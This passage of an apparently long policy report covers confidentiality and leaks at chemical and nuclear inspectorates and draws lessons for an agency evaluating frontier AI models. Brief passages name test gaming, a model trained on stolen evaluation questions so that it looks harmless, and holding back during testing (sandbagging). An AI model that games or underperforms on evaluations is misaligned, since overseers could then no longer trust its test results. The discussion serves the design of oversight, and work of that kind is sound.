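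The government office that handles the treaty gives Birch at least 48 hours' notice by telephone. Two to four inspectors land at a designated airport, where British officials check their passports, written mandate and equipment, which may include only items on an approved list. The team must reach the plant within 12 hours of landing.

Birch then briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because they arrive knowing little about how the plant works. It gives them a room that they can lock and seal whenever they leave. The inspectors propose a plan, discuss it with Birch and the officials, and tour the areas they want to see, such as control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and even the first-aid room. They do not operate any equipment. If they want a sample, Birch's staff take it while the inspectors watch.

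The inspectors check that Birch's declaration is accurate, that nobody has diverted the chemical to weapons, and that the plant is not making anything from the first schedule, which lists chemical weapons and their closest ingredients. For the first two checks, they compare quantities over three years or more. If Birch began a year with 5 tonnes, made 60, used 40 in its own inks, sold 18 and lost 1 as waste, 6 tonnes should have been left. To confirm the 18 tonnes, the inspectors read invoices, which name Birch's customers. The customer list is Highly Protected information, but the OPCW does not need to keep it, so Birch can show it to the inspectors during the inspection and then put it away.

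The visit may last 96 hours, with up to 24 more for writing the preliminary report. The form for the least sensitive class of plants has one column for what the company declared and another for what the inspectors verified, where they may write little more than "as declared". Birch and the officials read the draft and can point out errors or sensitive business information. They agree on the report's classification. Before the team leaves, the officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without Birch's consent. A final report normally follows within two weeks.

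Much of this would work at Alder, including the list of approved equipment, the sealed room and the check of hard drives at the end. The time limit would be harder to copy because an evaluator who finds something strange on the last afternoon may need another month to investigate it.

### What a company may cover, and what it then owes

Birch can't turn the inspectors away, but it can limit what they see of things unrelated to the treaty. The UK guide suggests removing papers from offices, shrouding equipment, logging off computers, switching off displays and admitting fewer inspectors to a sensitive area. Birch can also use *random selective access*. If it has forty filing cabinets, for example, it might let the inspectors choose one, and it may then black out unrelated secrets in the files. The inspectors see only a fraction of the files, but Birch can't know in advance which ones, so hiding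 evidence in any cabinet would be risky.

The OPCW's precautions also cover objects that inspectors might not think of as carrying information. Dust on a coat may contain a secret catalyst, so inspectors may have to change clothes, leave personal belongings outside, clean their instruments, or leave behind part or all of a device. Chemical analysis poses a similar risk, because an instrument that can detect traces of a nerve agent can also identify the ingredients of a product. The OPCW can run its instruments in a mode that displays only matches with a library of relevant chemicals.

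A company that hides something from inspectors still has to show that it is complying. If Birch switches off a control-room display, it could show the inspectors tank levels and delivery notes so they can work out the same quantity. The treaty states this duty most explicitly for *challenge inspections*, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

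The inspectors also make the final decision on what is relevant. If they still consider a fact relevant after full consultation, the state can't keep it out of the preliminary findings. If they can't see enough to rule out forbidden chemicals, they may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to all the other members that the country is breaking the treaty. The British operator could face prosecution. The guide warns companies that even routine use of covers will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions.

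This is a good rule for an AI agency to borrow. Alder could decline to show its training data, but if the evaluators then couldn't rule out that the model had learned to recognise tests, they would say so in their report. The agency would not need to win every argument about access, because the missing evidence would count against the company.

These arrangements have been tested less for state secrets. Challenge inspections, which can come with as little as 12 hours' notice, would be the main way into undeclared military sites, but according to the guide no member has ever requested one. Britain and other countries have only practised them. The United States has also passed a law that lets its president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right.

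### After an alleged breach

Suppose a former inspector tells one of Birch's rivals the temperature and catalyst that Birch uses. Because Birch has no right to demand an investigation itself, it has to persuade the British government to make an allegation, which the Director-General must then investigate. The Director-General must also act without an allegation if there is sufficient indication that someone has broken the rules. Under the OPCW policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever the intention or consequences. Carelessness that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation.

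When a breach of confidentiality is suspected, the Director-General first decides whether there is enough evidence to investigate. If there is, and the case affects a state, the Director-General informs the Executive Council. A current staff member under suspicion may lose duties, pay or access to files during the investigation. If the investigation takes more than three months, those involved receive an interim report. At the end they receive a full report, and any member state can request a version without the secrets.

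Serving staff who break confidentiality rules face the OPCW's ordinary disciplinary measures. The Director-General can reprimand a former inspector in writing, bar them from future employment at the OPCW, and take away financial entitlements such as money from the staff savings fund. These penalties would not deter a former inspector whom a competitor had paid well.

Only a national court can impose criminal punishment, and OPCW staff have immunity for what they do in their jobs. The Director-General may waive that immunity after a serious breach, but only if an investigation has established who was responsible and that the disclosure caused damage. Prosecution then requires a national law that covers the offence. Britain, for example, makes the unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under its Chemical Weapons Act a crime. If a former inspector has moved to a country outside the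 treaty, the Director-General can only seek permission to ask that country for help.

Birch would probably want money more than a conviction. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for any breach of confidentiality by its staff, and its policy does not require member states to pay compensation. Birch could sue the rival or the inspector, if it could find a court willing to hear the case. American firms can also sue their own government for losses that OPCW inspectors cause, under the law that put the treaty into effect in the United States.

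The bar on liability protects the OPCW, a small organisation, from claims it could never pay. It is easier to accept because inspectors take away so little. If an AI agency had the same protection, a company that let it hold its weights would risk a product worth billions of dollars and could get no compensation from the agency. That is another reason to keep the weights on the company's premises. The governments that set up the agency could also agree to compensate companies for leaks by its staff, as the US has done for the OPCW.

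### The Confidentiality Commission

If a state and the OPCW cannot agree about a breach, the case can go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The Conference of all member states can also refer disputes to it, and two states can choose it to settle a disagreement between them. The commission has places for 20 members, four from each of the world's five regional groups. According to the OPCW, they serve in a personal capacity for at most three two-year terms. They may not hold any other post in the organisation.

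The Commission tries mediation first, usually through a committee with one member from each region. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Under the policy, it can make a binding decision only if two states in dispute have agreed to that beforehand. It uses the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague as its registry, so that the OPCW does not manage the files of cases against itself. An early Commission report proposed that the parties pay the costs.

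There is no sign that the Confidentiality Commission has ever settled a dispute. The OPCW (2016) announced after that year's annual meeting that no one had called on the Commission since its creation in 1997. In 2024 its members were still practising on invented cases. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, the OPCW's deputy head, Odette Melono (2024), told them they were well equipped to act "if called upon", which suggests that no one had yet called on them.

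The lack of cases before the Commission may mean that inspectors have kept companies' secrets well, but it is only weak evidence that the system works. A company can't bring a case, and a government may not want to argue in front of 20 outsiders. A hearing would also show the secret to more people, and a state that wins gets only a recommendation. The Commission had no cases even while other things went wrong. iNFOnews' *Chemical watchdog chief expresses confidence in Douma report* describes a leaked letter about an investigation in Syria, and Russian officers tried to hack the OPCW in 2018.

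An AI agency would need a body that companies could bring claims to directly, and that could award damages and rule quickly. A ruling two years after a leak would come too late to protect a training method that rivals had already copied.

### Why chemical firms accepted inspection

Governments tested inspections before they agreed on the treaty. From the late 1980s, countries on both sides of the Cold War ran national trial inspections, many at working chemical plants, and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The trials gave firms a concrete idea of what inspectors would ask for, and the negotiators used the experience to find ways to check a plant without exposing its secrets. Britain also held practice challenge inspections at its military sites, where officials tried methods such as shrouding and random selection.

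The trials gave better evidence that inspectors could do their job than that they would keep what they saw confidential. The host country supplied most of the inspectors, so plants were mostly showing their processes to fellow nationals, who were unlikely to work for a foreign rival. The companies had usually volunteered and had time to prepare.

The confidentiality rules made the treaty easier for chemical companies to accept, but the companies must have wanted it for other reasons. They had a reputation to repair after press reports in the 1980s that Western firms had supplied the weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya. They were also used to inspections by safety and environmental officials. From 2000, the treaty's members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so American producers expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the US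 stayed out. Their trade association had helped to shape the treaty's rules and campaigned for ratification.

The OPCW uses laboratories in different countries so that members need not trust any one of them. But the US Senate made it a condition of ratification in 1997 that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, so American samples lack this check.

### The protocol that failed

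The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have created one, with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The protocol's confidentiality article followed the chemical weapons treaty almost word for word. It would have required the new organisation to work in the least intrusive way and ask only for information it needed. The confidentiality clauses were not a major obstacle in the talks. In one of the later drafts, only four passages of the article and six of its annex were still marked as disputed.

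Parts of industry objected anyway. The main American association of drug companies opposed routine visits, although it could accept investigations of specific suspicions under strict conditions. Its members had more to lose from a sample than Birch does. A few grams of thiodiglycol are worth almost nothing, whereas a few cells of the microbe that makes a drug can be enough for a competitor to grow more. The drug companies also feared false accusations. A vaccine plant has the same fermenters as a germ weapons plant, so inspectors would have had to look closely at its processes to tell them apart. In addition, drug companies did not face a ban on exports if the protocol failed.

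Several governments ran practice visits at biological plants, as they had at chemical ones, and concluded that managed access could protect the companies' secrets. The negotiators also weakened the routine visits until the host could decide how much to show. Neither step persuaded the American companies. In July 2001 the US delegation rejected the whole draft, and the talks collapsed that year.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, justified the decision partly by telling the other delegations that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also argued that it would not catch cheats and would undermine export controls. The new Bush administration disliked several other arms control agreements and would probably have rejected this one even if every drug company had been content. Most of America's allies, some of which have large drug industries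 of their own, had been ready to accept it. Other countries had different objections. Iran, for example, wanted the West to relax its export controls in return.

State secrets may have mattered as much as commercial ones. In September 2001, American newspapers revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The government had described the project as defensive, but declarations and visits would have made such work harder to keep secret.

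Secrecy probably did most of its harm indirectly, because each concession to companies and defence laboratories made the visits less likely to find anything. This helped the critics who argued that the protocol would be useless. Secrecy therefore contributed to the failure, but less than American distrust of the whole project did. The 1972 treaty still has no verification system, and its members were discussing compliance and verification in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Their next session is due to start on 7 December, and the working group has to report to a conference in 2027, as CBW Events (2026) noted later in the year.

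AI developers have the same problem with samples as drug companies, because a copy of a model's weights, like a living microbe, is the whole product. Governments could still give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, as the chemical industry had, by keeping untested models off their markets. The European Union is large enough for that threat to matter to any developer. The threat would be weaker against American and Chinese companies than the chemical trade ban was in 1997, because those companies could still sell in their very large home markets.

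## How has confidential information leaked from international inspectorates?

Governments entitled to read international inspectorates' confidential information have passed it to journalists, intelligence services have collected it, staff have disclosed it, and outsiders have broken into the inspectorates' computers. The public record of these leaks is incomplete, and espionage is probably the most undercounted, because a spy who copies a file keeps quiet about it and the agency may never notice, whereas everyone can see a leak to a newspaper.

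### Reports that reach the press

Before each quarterly meeting of the IAEA's Board, the Director General sends member states a report on Iran. Governments read it on GovAtom, a website open only to them. News agencies usually have the contents the same day, sometimes within minutes. On Friday 13 November 2026, the agency circulated a confidential report on Iran's refusal to discuss inspections. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story quoting the report, was online by 14:17 Beirut time. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) had covered another report by 4 June, six days before the Board released what appears to be the same document.

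Nobody has established who leaks these reports. The agency's roughly 180 member countries and its own staff all have the text, and reporters protect their sources. Governments are the most likely source because they have the most to gain. A report critical of Iran helps governments that want sanctions, and leaking it early lets them frame the argument before the Board meets.

In one case the journalists described the source. In November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph, said to be Iranian, with calculations of the yield of a nuclear weapon. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) quotes the AP's explanation that officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had leaked the graph to strengthen their case. After speaking to people who might know, Hibbs, who studies nuclear verification at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, concluded that the IAEA had probably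 seen the graph already and was debating whether it was genuine. People in Vienna speculated that Israeli or Western officials wanted to head off negotiations with Iran, but no proof emerged. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, would neither confirm nor deny that the IAEA knew of the document.

The graph was intelligence about one member state that another had apparently shared with the agency. To protect their sources, governments obscure details in such material before sharing it, which makes it harder for the agency to check. An AI agency would face the same problem if a government tipped it off that a company was hiding a large training run. If the tip then appeared in a newspaper, the agency would be under pressure to act before it had finished checking the evidence.

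Confidentiality rules can also make it hard for an inspectorate to defend itself after a leak. In August 2015, the Associated Press obtained a version of the confidential arrangement for inspecting Parchin, an Iranian military site. According to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*, Iranian experts were to collect the soil samples, photographs and video themselves, with Iranian equipment. Opponents of the nuclear deal with Iran seized on the story. Amano replied that people were misrepresenting the arrangement, but he could not show how, because he had a legal duty not to publish it. An AI agency would be in a worse position if someone leaked half of its report on Alder 4, because the half it would need to publish in reply might contain the dangerous instructions.

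### Iran's complaint of 2021

In December 2020, Reuters reported from a confidential IAEA document that Iran planned to install more advanced centrifuges underground at Natanz. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, promised legal action over the leak (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). He said that all the agency's reports on Iran and all its correspondence with Iran were confidential (Tasnim, *Iran Pledges Legal Action on Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report*, 2020). Two months later he set out the complaint in a letter that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954.

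Gharibabadi wrote that more than 1,000 people from all the member states could open confidential reports on GovAtom, including some who had left their countries' missions in Vienna but still had working accounts. The figure is Iran's own, but it is plausible because it comes to only about six people per country. He argued that Iran's agreement lets the agency inform only the Board. He also objected to the detail in the reports, which gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and described how Iran had built its plants. He complained that the UN Security Council, which received reports on the 2015 nuclear deal, released them before the Board had decided to.

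The letter also names Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010 and has since commented publicly on Iran's programme. Iran accused him of breaking his duty of secrecy and asked the agency to find out whether former officials could still access GovAtom. Iran did not say what he had disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge the accusation.

Gharibabadi proposed 13 measures. He wanted the agency to stamp its reports on Iran "confidential", limit them to the Board and replace GovAtom as the way of distributing them. He also suggested a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's little-used one. Such a commission would probably have made little difference, because it could not rule on a leak if nobody knew which government was responsible.

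The IAEA's only answer in the circular was a two-paragraph cover note saying it was circulating the letter for information. It has kept sending its reports to all member states. Iran was still complaining in November 2026, when a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the early leaks a "structural and intentional flaw" in how the agency is run and blamed pressure from the US and Europe, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). "Structural" is fair, since the agency distributes the reports to governments it cannot punish, but Baghaei gave no evidence that the agency intended the leaks.

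Iran worries most that the reports help its enemies choose targets, a concern it first raised in 2005. On 27 February 2026, Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) described a confidential report that discussed near-bomb-grade uranium stored at Isfahan. The US and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The press leak can hardly have given them new information, since both could read the report legitimately, the US as a Board member and Israel as a member of the agency. Restricting reports to the Board, as Iran proposed, would have shut out Israel but not the US.

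### Intelligence services

In a report of 31 May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA wrote that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi told reporters that the matter went back a few years. When reporters asked whether the documents were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency, he said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

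Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) point out in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the documents included questions inspectors were planning to ask in Iran. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained them. Iran denied everything within days. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna called the accusation slander without proof and demanded that the agency withdraw it (*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

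The agency has not published its evidence, but a press report gives its account some support. In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that IAEA papers, with notes in Persian, had circulated among senior Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006 and helped them prepare cover stories. Israel had taken the papers from an Iranian archive in 2018, so the report depends partly on one of Iran's enemies. If it is right, the papers passed from the IAEA to Iran, then to Israel, and then to the newspaper. It is unclear whether the 2025 finding concerns these papers.

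An AI agency can probably learn the most from the theft of questions. A state that knows what inspectors will ask can prepare a false explanation or clean a building. A company that obtained the evaluators' question bank could train its model to give harmless answers to those questions, which would make the test results worthless. Alder would not need a spy to get the questions, because its own servers logged them.

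Iran has made more serious accusations against the agency, with less evidence. In January 2012, after a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, Iran told the UN Security Council that the killers might have found their targets through IAEA interviews with scientists and through UN sanctions lists. The IAEA replied that it did not know Roshan and had never released his name. The sanctions lists did publicly name some scientists, including, from 2007, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's former weapons programme, who was killed in an attack in 2020. Because the lists were public, a link between UN documents and a killing would not prove that an inspector leaked anything.

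In June 2025 Iran said it had seized a large collection of secret Israeli files. Its intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, later said they listed 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, according to Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Iran's Fars news agency said the files proved that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had followed Israel's orders. But Ynetnews' *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* noted that the documents published by then did not appear to deal with him directly, and JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* reported no apparent concrete evidence in the first batch. Ynetnews' *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* reported Grossi as saying that the material Iran claimed to hold seemed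 to concern Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre that the IAEA inspects. His statement gives some support to Iran's claim that it stole Israeli files, but doesn't support the allegation that he worked for Israel.

Iran repeated its accusations during and after the war of 2026. In a letter of 3 April, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) objected that Grossi had disclosed sensitive safeguards information in media interviews in March, while Iran was under attack. Iran's mission in Vienna has also protested his remarks on the location of nuclear material (IMNA, *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*). In September, Iran's official news agency carried the claim that earlier breaches at the IAEA had helped saboteurs (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026).

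In November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, went further in responding to an American threat to bomb a site called Pickaxe Mountain. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had become part of the enemy and was passing information to it, according to Anadolu's *İran*. The Cuban state agency Prensa Latina reported the same charge in *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

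The complaint about interviews is the strongest of these, because Grossi did speak publicly about where the material might be. Whether he revealed anything confidential depends on what was already known, and on whether he was drawing on Iran's declarations or on satellite pictures. Iran has published no document showing that he or his staff passed files to Israel. Israel has had its own good sources in Iran, as the archive theft showed, and wouldn't have needed the agency for most of what it did. Still, the agency cannot disprove the charge without opening its records, which its secrecy rules forbid.

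The evidence of espionage is much stronger for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few staff of its own. Governments lent it experts, paid their salaries and supplied equipment, and some of the experts came from intelligence services. From 1996, inspectors also carried radio scanners to overhear Iraqi guards moving documents and equipment to keep them from the inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this operation, which required foreign help with codes and translation.

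The United States used UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs, for its own spying. In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay stations for UNSCOM's remote cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. The US government denied having used the commission to undermine the Iraqi regime, and Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied having let any country use it for its own ends. It remains unclear how much the intercepted messages helped the US and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and most Western governments had dismissed this as an excuse for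 obstructing inspections. Iraq did use it as an excuse to hide what it had done, but the accusation was also partly true.

Evaluators on loan from national AI institutes would resemble UNSCOM's inspectors rather than the IAEA's. If one government also supplied the secure computers for tests, its technicians could copy everything that passed through them. Whichever country the agency relied on for its best people and computers would pose a greater risk than obvious rivals, because everybody would be watching the rivals.

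### The Douma documents

The most damaging staff leak came from the OPCW. On 7 April 2018, an attack killed about 40 people in Douma, a Syrian town then held by rebels. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two gas cylinders found in buildings there were important evidence. If they had been dropped from the air, suspicion would fall on the Syrian government, because it and its allies controlled the airspace.

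In May 2019 an engineering assessment of the cylinders appeared on the website of a group of academics critical of Western policy on Syria. Its author argued that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the document's date as 27 February 2019, two days before the mission's final report. WikiLeaks later published internal emails and other documents.

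The leaks are associated with two former employees. One, Ian Henderson, questioned whether the cylinders fell from a height. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) describes a memo according to which he visited the scene and spent five weeks in charge of the OPCW's control post in Syria. He also wrote that he had been assigned to analyse the cylinders and then excluded from the work. The second, who used the name "Alex", disputed the chemistry.

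The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, began an inquiry in July 2019. Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that the organisation's deputy head led it with help from two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 witnesses, but the two former inspectors, whom the OPCW called A and B, declined to take part. Arias described the inquiry as independent and external, which somewhat overstates its independence because his own deputy led it.

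The investigators found that both men had committed deliberate and serious breaches of confidentiality. They said Inspector A was not a member of the mission and had played a minor supporting role. He had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' analyses, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. But the inquiry did not establish how the assessment reached the website, so the best-known leak in the OPCW's history has no officially identified source. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an article critical of the OPCW, quotes the inquiry's conclusion that there was an "insufficient evidential basis" for finding that Inspector A had sent the assessment to the website.

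According to the Daily Herald, Arias said the two were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1* (2020) called Alex's claims about the chemistry flawed and hugely overstated. On this view, the leaks gave outsiders a few pages chosen by people who had seen only part of the file, while the OPCW's duty of secrecy kept it from publishing the rest.

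The dissenters' supporters say that the OPCW suppressed a scientific disagreement. Alex reportedly said that most of the team considered the published reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent", a claim that Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) treats sceptically. In a statement published in the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, called the evidence of irregular behaviour convincing. The foundation, which supports whistleblowers, had assembled a panel to hear Alex. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious*, it then organised an open letter asking member states to let all the inspectors report their differing views, and 16 people besides the panel signed it, including the film director Oliver Stone.

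The OPCW said it had left out the engineering assessment because determining who placed the cylinders was beyond the mission's mandate. In *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, critics called this an excuse and pointed out that the mission's own reports had discussed the cylinders. A separate OPCW team with a mandate to assign blame concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, rejects that conclusion too.

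The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Disclosing the documents broke the OPCW's rules, whatever the motive, and the later investigation makes it unlikely that the dissenters were right about the cylinders. But the leaks revealed a real disagreement among staff that member states could not have known about from the final report. They also did not endanger any company's secrets or tell anyone how to make a weapon.

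An AI evaluator could face a harder version of this choice. Suppose one of the six evaluators believes that Alder 4 can still help people grow a dangerous virus, and the agency approves it anyway. Staying silent could lead to deaths if the evaluator is right, but so could leaking the transcripts to prove it, since they might show readers how to grow the virus.

### Break-ins

On 13 April 2018, while the OPCW was working on both Douma and the poisoning in Salisbury, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers outside its headquarters in The Hague. They had parked a hired car at the hotel next door. In the boot was equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network, with a coat over the antenna. The Dutch government expelled the four the same day. In October it published photographs, passports and a taxi receipt, and identified the men as members of Russia's military intelligence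 service. Russia said they had been on a routine trip.

The Dutch stopped this operation before the officers could get into the network. They found that the team planned to travel on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia had obtained confidential findings from Spiez, and that the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent made in Western countries, in a Salisbury sample. The OPCW explained that its own laboratory had put a related chemical into a control sample to check the quality of the analysis. Nobody has publicly explained how Russia got the finding. To correct Lavrov, the OPCW had to reveal something about how it tests its laboratories, though this did it little harm.

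The IAEA has had smaller intrusions. In 2011 it looked into suspicions, never confirmed, that Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than a hundred experts who had worked with the agency, and demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA confirmed the theft and said the details came from an old server it had already shut down. It said it had no sign that the intruders had reached safeguards information.

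Other UN bodies have lost more information. In July 2019, hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. A fix had been available for months. The UN told its staff to change their passwords but did not tell them about the break-in. They and the public learned of it in January 2020, when The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, published the contents of a leaked internal report. Hackers also broke into the UN's civil aviation agency in Montreal in 2016. In 2019, Canadian journalists revealed that staff had tried to hide how badly the agency had handled the attack.

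Most companies in Europe have to report serious losses of personal data to a regulator, but UN organisations generally do not, because they have legal immunity. The delays in Geneva and Montreal are another reason to suspect that few intrusions are known because organisations rarely disclose them. An AI agency's founding treaty could require the agency to tell companies within, say, three days if an intruder had entered a system holding their files.

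### What the leaks cost and what might have stopped them

The IAEA has lost nearly all its access to Iran's bombed sites, but mostly for reasons other than leaks. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes of June 2025. In September it agreed with the agency to restart inspections, but then said it would suspend that agreement when UN sanctions returned, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 20 November, Iran said the agreement was over. Two months later, the IAEA warned that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Grossi has since told the Board that the agency has been unable to verify the programme for over a year, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported. The dispute reached the Security Council in the autumn of 2026, with Iran still refusing access, according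 to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026).

Iran's stated reason in November 2026 was the threat of further American attacks. Leaks probably mattered more as a grievance, because they helped Iran present the agency as a tool of its enemies. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes Iran's campaign against Grossi after the strikes as a political attack alongside its military response.

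The damage can also spread beyond the country concerned. Within days of the 2012 leak, Iran's ambassador told the Board that Western countries wanted to use safeguards to spy on developing ones. Russia was already objecting to the agency's growing reliance on intelligence from governments, and wanted member states to formally approve the agency's new methods. Hibbs warned that governments would cooperate with those methods only if they trusted the agency to handle the information properly.

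| Leak | Main cost | Safeguard most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA reports on Iran in the press | A lasting grievance for Iran; the agency could not answer partial accounts | Same-day publication of a version fit for the public, so that there is less to leak |
| The 2012 graph | More suspicion of intelligence from governments | None at the agency, if the government that owned the graph leaked it |
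| The Parchin arrangement | Doubts about whether the inspection was serious | Iran's consent in advance to a public summary |
| IAEA documents in Iran's hands | Inspectors' questions lost their surprise | Unknown without the route; keeping questions within the team until the visit would have narrowed it |
| Espionage through UNSCOM | The commission lost its reputation and, with the bombing, its future in Iraq | Inspectors on the UN's own payroll, and equipment it had bought and checked itself |
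| The Douma documents | Years of argument about the OPCW's honesty | A formal way for staff to put their dissent before member states |
| The 2018 operation in The Hague | No known loss of data | Dutch counter-intelligence did stop it |
| The IAEA's old server | Experts' names and contact details | Wiping the server when it went out of use |
| UN servers in 2019 | Staff trust; the full loss is not public | Installing the available software fix |

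Leaks from UNSCOM led to the clearest reform. Its inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing of December 1998 and never returned. Iraq had already stopped cooperating by then, so press reports of spying did not cause the break, but they helped make UNSCOM impossible to revive. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that none should flow back to them. The commission began work in Iraq in November 2002, after almost four years without UN inspections for chemical and biological weapons.

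After the Douma inquiry, the OPCW reviewed its rules to reduce the risk of further breaches. Stricter rules might have deterred the inspectors, but a way to register dissent would have addressed their reason for going outside the organisation. An AI agency could let any evaluator attach a sealed objection to a report, which a small panel with full access would read before the model goes on sale. The panel could disclose that someone had objected and publish its answer without releasing the transcripts.

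Leaks by governments are the hardest to prevent. The IAEA could close old accounts and give each reader a slightly different copy, so that it could trace a published page to its source. That would catch a careless diplomat who forwards a file, but not one who reads the main points to a reporter over the phone. The agency might also be reluctant to identify the source if it were a government that contributes a large share of the budget.

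An AI agency should therefore assume that anything it sends to all its members will reach journalists the same day. In Alder's case, the summary for member states could give the verdict and the kind of danger, but it would have to leave out the prompt that got past the model's refusals and the details of the flaw in the water utilities' software.

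## What must evaluators see of an AI model, and what does each kind of access expose?

An agency that expects leaks should hold as little information as it can. But evaluators who see too little of a model may pass one that is dangerous, and that error is harder to correct than failing a safe one. If the evaluators wrongly conclude that Alder 4 can help people grow a virus, Alder will dispute the result and they will test again. But if the model does have that ability and they miss it, Alder will put the model on sale and nobody will have much reason to look further.

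*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into use of the model, information about it, and time. It sorts use of the model into black-box access (seeing only outputs), grey-box access (seeing some internals) and white-box access (full use of internals, including retraining). Deeper access generally makes tests more accurate and exposes more of the company's secrets. The danger to the public depends at least as much on which version of the model evaluators get as on how deep their access is.

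### Black-box access

An evaluator with black-box access asks the model questions and reads its answers. Developers can make this access more useful without revealing the model's internals. They can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a *helpful-only* version, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also show the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which helps evaluators tell whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability or is holding back. Most of the tests on Alder 4 needed no more than this, including the automated questions, the trial with volunteers and the test on a copy of a company network.

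The main weakness is that evaluators see only the answers that happen to come up. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get 999 useless answers and one set of dangerous instructions. If each attempt has a probability p of producing the instructions, the chance of missing them in n attempts is:

chance of a miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

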